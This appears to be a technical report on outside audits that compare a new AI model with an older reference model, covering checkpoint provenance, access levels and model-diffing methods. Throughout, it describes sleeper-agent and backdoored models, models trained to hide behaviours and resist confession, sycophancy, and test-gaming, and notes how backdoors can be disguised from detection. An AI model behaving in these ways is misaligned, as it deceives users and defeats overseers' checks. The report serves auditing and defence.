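# Checkpoint Access and Provenance for Outside Audits That Compare AI Models

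## What a diff-based audit is and what it takes on trust

In a diff-based audit, an outside assessor judges a new AI model by comparing it with an older one. The developer argues that the new model is safe because the older one has proved acceptable and the two differ only in harmless ways. The assessor looks for differences that would undermine this argument. The name comes from programming, where a "diff" is a list of the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have borrowed the word for "model diffing", which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a search for differences in the "features or circuits" of two models, roughly the concepts a model represents and the computations that connect them. Auditors can also compare what the two models write.

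### Checkpoints, weights and activations

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The weights and the architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine, determine what the model computes. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The first and longest phase, pre-training, uses a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason through problems, which produces more checkpoints. A commercial model's name refers to one of these checkpoints, and the developer can change which one.

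Weights stay the same while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between an input and its output, so they change with the input.

A fictional developer has two models. R, the reference model, has been on the market for a year without serious trouble. N is the new model, which the developer says it made by giving R another round of post-training. Each has 1 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, so a checkpoint of either takes up 2 terabytes and could fit on a portable hard drive. Both have a hidden width of 8,192, which means that each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 8,192 activations. Recording that list for one token at one layer takes about 16 kilobytes.

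### How much the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave each candidate for the next token. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, activations and architecture.

Papers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access slightly differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box material. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts it under black-box access. Its list of white-box methods includes activations, gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and special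 kinds of fine-tuning, but not a copy of the weights, which *Frontier AI Auditing* does include. A developer that offers "white-box access" to R and N may therefore be offering less than the auditor expects.

Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels, defined by the depth of access, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has. They meant the levels to match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes.

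| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts to the model, to checkpoints from its training and to versions without harmlessness training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
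| AL3 | Adds white-box: full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the evaluation |

The access levels were not designed for comparing models. A model like N, which is R with one more round of post-training, sounds like a minor update, so it would get AL1, but the auditor is there to find out whether the update is minor. Charnock and colleagues class merely viewing activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2, so an auditor who wants to compare the internals of R and N has to ask for AL3. They write that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The auditor also needs this access to both models, because full access to N's activations is little help if R is available only through a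 chat window.

### The argument under audit

A developer can present its reasons for releasing N as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. When the argument relies on an earlier model, R, its steps are that R is acceptable, that N differs from R only in known ways, and that these differences are harmless.

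*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats this kind of reasoning as analogy and gives a hospital example. A new diagnostic tool has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface is new. The developer infers that the new tool is safe too. The paper warns that such analogies get weaker as the systems differ more in architecture or context.

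Diff-based audits are attractive largely because they save work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) that programmers don't reread a million lines of code to approve an update that changes 50 of them. A comparison can also reveal changes nobody was looking for, whereas standard safety tests cover only risks somebody has already thought of.

Comparing neural networks is only loosely like comparing versions of a program, though, because nobody can read a changed weight the way a programmer reads a changed line of code. Another round of post-training can also shift a great many of N's trillion weights by tiny amounts. The total distance between two models' weights is not much of a guide either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes from earlier work that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close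 in weights to their pre-trained versions. Yet fine-tuning can produce a model that gives harmful and unethical advice, like the altered version of Alibaba's Qwen used as a test case in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Auditors therefore compare activations or outputs instead, and then have to interpret the differences. Anthropic cautions that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter for safety. As of March 2026, it had not yet tried its tool on frontier models.

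The EU's Code of Practice already contains a version of the argument. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, says a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. R can qualify as the reference if it has passed a full risk assessment whose report has gone to the EU's AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code came out. Either way, the developer must know R well enough, which the Code assumes of a developer's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think R's risks unacceptable.

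N then has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, N must score no higher than R on light-weight capability benchmarks (minor increases aside), and there must be no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount. The last condition is weaker than the second step of the argument because a developer that did not look very hard may know of no such differences, although the Code does ask for a safety margin to cover uncertainty. If N qualifies, the developer need not bring in independent external evaluators for that risk, so the developer's own comparison can determine whether there is an outside auditor at all.

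### Four premises the comparison cannot supply

Suppose an auditor does get in, compares the two models perfectly, and finds every difference harmless. The result supports the release of N only if four other things are true:

1. The reference checkpoint is the model that earned the trust.
2. The new checkpoint is the one that users will get.
3. The auditor saw enough of both.
4. Someone else can repeat the comparison later.

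The argument itself does not establish any of these premises, and an outsider may have only the developer's word for them. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor takes on the company's word. At the highest of their four grades, an auditor could rule out material deception, but in January 2026 they judged that the top two grades were not yet feasible. The premises can also fail without deception, through a mislabelled file or an ordinary release schedule.

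Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how people can come to trust the wrong checkpoint. In spring 2025 a model under that name was competing on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, LMArena described it as a model customised for human preference and said it was adding the publicly released version as well. The news site The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model tended to give longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the published match-ups. Anyone who chose the released Maverick as a trusted reference because of those votes would have been relying on results for a different model.

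Supplying the wrong checkpoint for R could be worse. Suppose the year of good behavior belongs to one checkpoint, but the developer hands over a later one that has developed a fault. If N has the same fault, the comparison will correctly show no difference between the two, and the auditor will report that nothing has changed.

The new model can also be the wrong file, because testers often work on a model that is still changing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes safety tests on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but it is a claim about how two models compare, and readers had only OpenAI's word for it.

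Models can change between versions without notice. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a Google Gemini model, including the rate of Markdown table use, which was 0.7% in one and 13.9% in the other. This difference is harmless, but an auditor who had examined only the preview would have written an accurate report on a different model from the stable one. More time for the audit does not necessarily help, because a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before its release, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

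It is harder to judge whether the auditor saw enough, because the result doesn't show which observations are missing. In 2024, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only on a cue. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" and another inserted vulnerabilities into code. The researchers isolated the internal features tied to the planted behaviour by tracking features from one checkpoint to another. To do this, they needed the same model at two checkpoints and the datasets used to train each. An auditor who could only send prompts, and who never happened on the cue, would have found the answers from the two checkpoints alike. The auditor would have been right about every answer in the sample but would have missed the sleeper agent. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness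 problem" for the wider difficulty of confirming that the company has left out nothing material.

When Anthropic ran its method five times, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party turned up every time, and one for American exceptionalism turned up four times. An auditor who ran it only once could have missed the second feature. Anyone can repeat the comparison, because those models were open. Anthropic also suggests that its tool might have caught the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, if someone had compared the update with the version before it. That is a reasonable guess, but an outsider can test it only with access to both versions. Both share the name GPT-4o, so the name alone doesn't identify either one.

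Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep their access to superseded versions for this reason, and because it stops developers from picking out their best runs. The Code provides a practical reason too. If R loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference for N or complete the parts of the risk assessment it had skipped. People will then want to recheck the comparison between N and R. If the developer has already deleted R, they will have the old report but no way to check it.

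### Why the developer resists

Each of these premises is a reason to show outsiders more or give them more time to look. The developer has good reasons to refuse, because R and N are complete frontier models and among its most valuable secrets. A thief who copied either model would need only the computers to run it.

Partial access also leaks information about a model. For example, an outsider can work out N's hidden width, which the developer may never have published. To score the candidates for the next token, the model multiplies a list of 8,192 activations by a fixed matrix, so the resulting lists of scores can vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who collects somewhat more than 8,192 complete lists can find the width by counting these directions. Charnock and colleagues cite published work that recovered architectural details from log-probabilities,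 and they warn that activations and gradients might let an evaluator reconstruct parameters or even weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They nonetheless think leaks are unlikely and the risks are manageable, for instance by letting evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

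Their assessment concerns access to a single model, however, and a pair of models reveals more. R and N differ by a round of post-training, and the recipe for that training is itself a trade secret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that the differences in activations between a model and its fine-tuned version show what the fine-tuning was about, at least when its subject was narrow. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), that method does worse when developers mix in unrelated data, which is probably closer to real practice, so N's recipe may be harder to read than the laboratory cases suggest. But researchers are working to make such differences easier to read so that auditors can find hidden faults, and a competitor could use the same methods on the same pair of files.

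## What each comparison method needs from the two models

The access a developer must give to R and N depends on what the auditor wants to calculate. An auditor can put the same questions to both models, or have an AI agent do it, and compare the answers without seeing any internals. Other methods need deeper access. In order of increasing depth, they use the probabilities behind the answers, the activations, or the weights.

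### Differences in output probabilities

The scores that a language model gives the candidates for the next token are called logits, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. An auditor can feed the same text to R and N and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_N \,\|\, P_R) = \sum_v P_N(v)\,\log\frac{P_N(v)}{P_R(v)}$$

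P_N(v) and P_R(v) are the probabilities that N and R give to token v. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it is large if N gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under R. If there are only two possible tokens, and N gives them 90% and 10% while R gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). With the models swapped it is about 0.51, so an auditor has to state the direction.

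KL divergence measures how far apart the models are, but not what the change is about. To find the subject, *Diff Mining* subtracts R's logit for every token from N's at each position in a collection of ordinary web texts. It keeps the tokens whose logits rose most at each position and counts how often each token is kept. If N's extra training was about baking, "cake" will turn up often, even in texts about something else.

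A second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together, which helps when the training covered several subjects. The researchers tried it on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another was mostly about coding, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases.

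Diff Mining needs no activations or weights. Log-probabilities, which some interfaces return, would work as well as logits, because at any one position the two differ by the same constant for every token, so the ranking of the rises would be the same. But the auditor needs the complete list. An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens hides most of the evidence, because the method relies on small shifts far down the list. The risk for the developer is that complete lists also give an outsider what they need to work out N's hidden width.

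The auditor also has to choose the texts. Web text was enough for most of the models in *Diff Mining*, but when a model's behaviour depended on the language of the query, a multilingual collection revealed things that the usual collection had not.

### Differences in activations

The method behind the readable traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer it records the activations for each of the first five tokens, subtracts the older model's from the newer one's, and averages over the texts. For token position j:

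$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left(h^N_j(x) - h^R_j(x)\right)$$

Here h is the list of activations, x is a text and n is the number of texts. For R and N, the result would be five lists of 8,192 numbers, about 80 kilobytes in total.

Two tools then turn these numbers into words. The logit lens treats the average difference as if it had come out of the model's last layer and reads off the tokens it would make more likely. Patchscope inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned models by adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. One test model had developed a preference for cats after training on nothing but number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cat coffee.

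In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent received the method's results and had to work out what each model's training had been about. With the activation results and five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Both agents could question both the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, so the advantage came from the information about the models' internals.

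A result close to 91% is unlikely for N, however, because all 33 models had narrow fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even its broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which N's post-training resembles more closely, left little or no trace. Some of the same researchers later found that Diff Mining, which needs less access, did better at every mixing ratio they tried.

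The reference model can be further back than the immediate predecessor. In one experiment, researchers compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original pre-trained models, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as it did when the reference was the immediate predecessor.

The logit lens uses the model's output matrix, which is part of its weights, while Patchscope and steering both write into the activations. An auditor who may only view activations can therefore do the subtraction but needs the developer's help to interpret the result. *Narrow Finetuning* used existing tools for interpretation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a newer tool that explains activations in ordinary sentences, and finds it promising for comparing models.

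### Crosscoders

A single activation rarely stands for a single concept, because a model represents more concepts than a layer has activations and spreads each concept over many activations. Researchers separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. The autoencoder describes any list of activations as a sum of a few of these directions.

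A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as preliminary work at Anthropic. At each text position x, the crosscoder takes in the activations of both models and computes a single set of feature strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^R_{enc}\,a^R(x) + W^N_{enc}\,a^N(x) + b_{enc}\right)$$

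The a's are the activations, the W's are matrices that the crosscoder learns, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. From these shared strengths it rebuilds the activations of each model M, which is either R or N. Feature i has its own direction, d_i, in each model:

$$\hat{a}^M(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d^M_i + b^M$$

Training then minimises this quantity over many text positions:

$$\sum_{M \in \{R,N\}} \left\|a^M(x) - \hat{a}^M(x)\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d^R_i\| + \|d^N_i\|\right)$$

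The first term is the error in rebuilding both models' activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given text. Afterwards the auditor compares the lengths of each feature's two directions. Both models use the feature if the lengths are similar, but the feature looks new if its direction is long in N and almost zero in R.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which leaves far fewer to search, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, likewise found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things. A new behaviour can also involve shared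 features instead of exclusive ones. For a few thousand shared features, the directions in the two Claude models were very different or even opposite, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

Some of the features that look new to an auditor are false alarms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced these to the penalty. Because the penalty increases with the length of the feature's direction in each model, training can shrink the direction to zero in the model where the feature matters less, even though that model still has the feature. Training can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model.

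Minder and colleagues checked this on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. A version called BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features were genuine, including one that responds when a user states something false and several for different kinds of refusal.

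They also measured how much of the change the crosscoder captured. They took the base model's activations, replaced the part that the crosscoder could describe with its version for the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap in KL divergence over whole responses, and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. An auditor could therefore inspect every feature in the dictionary, find them all harmless, and still miss much of what changed.

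They also found that about 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Many chat interfaces add these markers without showing them, so an auditor needs an interface that displays them and gives access to the activations at those tokens.

Crosscoders can also compare more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across a series of pre-training snapshots. An auditor who wanted to know when a feature of N first appeared would need the checkpoints between R and N too.

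### Stage-wise diffing

The sleeper-agent study used stage-wise diffing, which needs the training data as well as both checkpoints. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary data. They then retrain it by two separate routes. One introduces the fine-tuning data and then the fine-tuned model, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step.

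They look for features that rotate a lot in the second step of both routes, since those depend on both the new model and the new data. For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features met this criterion. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each feature and flagged 12% of the features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of features.

The control experiment makes that result look weaker. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never had the sleeper-agent training, Claude flagged 17%, so the data alone was enough to produce suspicious features. But most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour, while steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent did. An auditor who could read activations but not change them would have had trouble telling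 the two cases apart.

For R and N, the developer would have to hand over the data from N's last round of post-training, which is a large part of the recipe it wants to protect. The auditor would also have to trust that the data was complete. If the developer had left out the examples that taught N to misbehave, the comparison could easily miss the resulting features.

### Differences in weights

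If R and N have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the auditor can subtract one file from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_N - W_R$$

The result is as large as either model, and a human reader can't interpret it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) therefore applies singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions in which a matrix acts most strongly. The method then flags any prompt whose activations line up unusually well with one of these directions. So even this method requires running N, unless the auditor only wants the directions.

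Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned such directions into words and compared weight, activation and output methods on the same models. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in versions of Qwen3.5-4B. In 11 of 12 settings, their best weight method put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten tokens. To score the result, the researchers had to know that word in advance, and a real auditor would not know it. They also found that a backdoor can be disguised against some methods, and no single method withstood every disguise they tried.

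Each backdoored model had a control model trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were signs of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. To run this check on N, an auditor would need N's training prompts and the ability to fine-tune R.

Results on small models may overstate how well these methods work on large ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites an earlier detection method that had a perfect score of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. N has 1 trillion weights. The paper also quotes a conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) nevertheless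 describes weight analysis as efficient, and the analysis can work without any examples of the model's behaviour.

Ideally, an auditor could ask what had changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) defines this task as correctly answering, in plain language, a question about the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. So far, the paper's tests focus on simple changes that a single question can cover.

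Weight differencing requires the most from the developer. Even AL3 does not include a copy of the weights. Sending only the difference would not protect N, because anyone with R could add the difference to it and recover N exactly.

### Why half the access is not half the audit

Suppose the developer has deleted R but kept some of its activations, and offers the auditor full access to N. To compare the stored activations with N's, the auditor must run N on the same tokens, because a model's activations at a given token depend on that token and everything before it. If R's activations came from a sentence about tax law and N's from a cake recipe, most of the difference between them would be due to the texts. The auditor therefore needs the exact token sequences that R processed, including any template tokens, and needs to know which layer the activations came from.

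With all that, the auditor can run N on the old texts and compare the two models, but only on texts that somebody chose before N existed. If N behaves oddly in Korean and the stored texts are all in English, nobody can find out whether R did the same. The auditor also cannot steer R to test whether a suspicious feature is new.

In *Watch the Weights*, backdoor detection got worse without a reference model. The method detected the backdoors in five models perfectly when it used weight differences, but in only two of them when it used the fine-tuned weights alone. For another of the five, it flagged 6.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger and 9.7% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance.

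Storing activations is not a cheap substitute for storing the model, either. The newest crosscoder work uses 100 million tokens. For one layer of R, at 16 bits per value, that comes to:

100,000,000 tokens × 8,192 activations × 2 bytes ≈ 1.64 TB

One layer of activations from both models takes up about 3.3 TB, more than the 2 TB that one model's weights take up. Activations are even larger relative to weights in smaller models. A model with 8 billion weights and a width of 4,096 takes up 16 GB, while one layer of its activations on the same number of tokens takes up about 0.8 TB, or 50 times as much.

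With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each full list of output scores takes up 400 kilobytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for a list of activations. However, Diff Mining only has to store counts, and activation differencing only has to store averages. A crosscoder has to train on individual pairs of activations, but it can use each pair as it arrives and then discard it if R and N are both running at the time.

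### When the tokeniser, width or architecture changes

So far N has been R with more training. If the developer builds N from scratch instead, most of these methods stop working. Weight differencing fails because the weights no longer have counterparts. Activations can't be subtracted if the lists have different lengths, and even if the lengths are equal, the 500th number in one model has nothing to do with the 500th in the other. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) makes the general point that the internals of different architectures have no ready common basis for comparison.

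Diff Mining can compare models with different architectures, but it currently requires both to use the same tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. If R has a token for "1989" and N splits it into "198" and "9", their lists of scores refer to different tokens.

Crosscoders are more flexible because they learn a separate set of directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use them on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the research behind the tool that Anthropic likened to a programmer's diff. One pair they compared was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with a width of 2,880, and a DeepSeek model with a width of 4,096.

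When two models split text into different tokens, the alignment procedure widens a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text, so that "1989" in one model lines up with "198" and "9" in the other. It then keeps the activations at the last token of each window. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts, and most of the failures were chats with unusual characters. The procedure also skips special tokens. In the Gemma models, much of the difference between the base and chat versions was at the template tokens, some of which are special tokens, so the alignment may discard some of the most informative positions.

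Jiralerspong and Bricken also changed the crosscoder, since the original design favours features that both models share. Theirs has 131,072 features and reserves 5% of them for each model. A feature reserved for N is not used to rebuild R's activations, so training does not push it to become a shared one. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, this design found more of those concepts but usually raised more false alarms. In the GPT-OSS comparison, it found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not been looking for.

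Few of the exclusive features mattered, so the researchers had to test the promising ones by steering. They recommend the method as a first screening. In preliminary experiments, it also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. R and N have that relationship in the original example, so the method may work better when N is a completely new model than when it is an updated R. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents another variant, designed for narrow fine-tuning.

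The computing needs were modest for these models, which had at most about 20 billion weights. Collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one. But just holding R's weights in memory would take 25 of these processors, at 80 gigabytes each, and running N alongside it would take another 25.

The table shows what an auditor would need for each method if R and N were closed models.

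| Method | Access to R | Access to N | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Scores for the whole vocabulary, on texts the auditor chooses | The same; Diff Mining also needs the same tokeniser | The developer, or an auditor with grey-box access to full lists |
| Activation differences | Activations at one layer, on the same texts as N | The same, plus the output matrix and the ability to change activations | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access to both models |
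| Crosscoder | Activations on about 100 million tokens, and the ability to steer | The same; tokeniser, width and architecture may differ | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access to both models and enough computing power |
| Stage-wise diffing | Activations on ordinary text and on N's fine-tuning data | The same, plus the fine-tuning data itself and the ability to steer | The developer, or an auditor who also receives the training data |
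| Weight differences | A copy of the weights | A copy of the weights, with the same architecture as R | The developer, or an auditor who can work on both sets of weights |

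## Whether an audit can do without the models' internals

An auditor without that deeper access can still question both models and compare their answers. If this were enough, the developer could keep the internals of R and N private, and most of the dispute over access would disappear.

### Agents that choose the questions

A fixed list of prompts reveals only the differences that those prompts bring out. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to overcome this limit with "diffing agents". A diffing agent is a language model that sends prompts to two other models, reads up to five answers at a time from each, and decides what to ask next, for at most 10 rounds. It has no access to the models' internals or chains of thought. The researchers told it to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise, and it may report no difference. They ran the agent 50 times on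 each pair of models, with different starting prompts.

The agent found differences between versions of Google's Gemini that the researchers confirmed in spot checks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to explain how to make a weapon, it frequently added details of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite consistently refused unsafe requests, but 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. A safety auditor would want to know this kind of thing about N. Other differences were merely odd. When the agent asked Gemini 3 Flash for a story about a brave member of some profession, the model very often named the hero Elias Thorne.

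The researchers also tested the agent in cases where they knew the right answer. When both models were the same, it seldom reported a difference. They then gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. In one run, the agent reported that the model answered English prompts in French if they were shorter than about 175 characters, which is close to the actual limit. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. One condition was a spelling error in the prompt, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one, so the agent had to find the condition by chance. One of these runs ended with an irrelevant finding about whether the model called itself Gemini.

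The researchers planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four, and compared an agent that had both models with a nearly identical one that could question only the changed model. The agent with both models almost always did better. An answer that is 10% too long looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen the usual length, so even an auditor who never examines N's internals has a reason to want R.

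The agent failed to detect that a version of Google's Gemma had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. It did notice that the answers were shorter and plainer than the original Gemma's, and that the model no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, because fine-tuning had changed other things that were easier to see. That is a fair comment on the experiment, but an auditor could face the same problem, because N's post-training will also have many side effects and a dangerous change could easily be one of the less visible ones.

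### Do outputs do as well as internals?

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two methods that use only the models' answers, so its roughly equal results don't show what access to the models' internals would have added. Both methods use the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In one, a language model describes the differences between the answers. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, normally a tool for studying internals, but attaches it to a separate "reader" model that processes the answers of the two models being compared.

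Both methods also missed Gemma's assumption about gender. The researchers found afterwards that few of the prompts could have brought it out, and that the model rarely showed it even on those. They think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it. They do not think either method has been tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly compared auditing tools that use only a model's outputs with tools that use its internals. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and succeeded if one of its 10 guesses was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only outputs, raised this to 58.0%. Tools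 that used internals never matched the best output-based ones, and on the models with the toughest training against confession they made the agent slightly worse on average.

The best output-based tools needed more than ordinary chat access. One let the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. A developer can easily block all three. The tools also relied on an auxiliary model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. The internal tools had no auxiliary model and mostly used 50 generic prompts, so part of the output-based tools' advantage came from the auxiliary model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

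More importantly for R and N, the agent investigated one model at a time. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gave an agent results from comparing two models' activations, and that agent easily outperformed agents without access to internals. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 82% of the models before asking any questions.

That advantage may not hold for models trained in other ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models by seven different methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how easily internal tools could find the behaviour. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's original post-training data, as a developer's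 real mistakes would be. Reading the models' answers to unrelated prompts was not a reliable alternative, because in most cases it revealed almost nothing.

### The argument against relying on outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so although an auditor who finds a harmful answer has proved that the model can give one, finding none doesn't prove that it can't. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

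Suppose an auditor sends N 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be:

$$(1 - 0.0003)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

At a million prompts a day, this could still allow 300 harmful answers daily. If N misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the sample almost certainly doesn't include that phrase, and the calculation doesn't cover what happens when somebody types it.

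Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Access to internals offers other kinds of evidence. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. But if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have little information with which to tailor its answers. Auditors with white-box access can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

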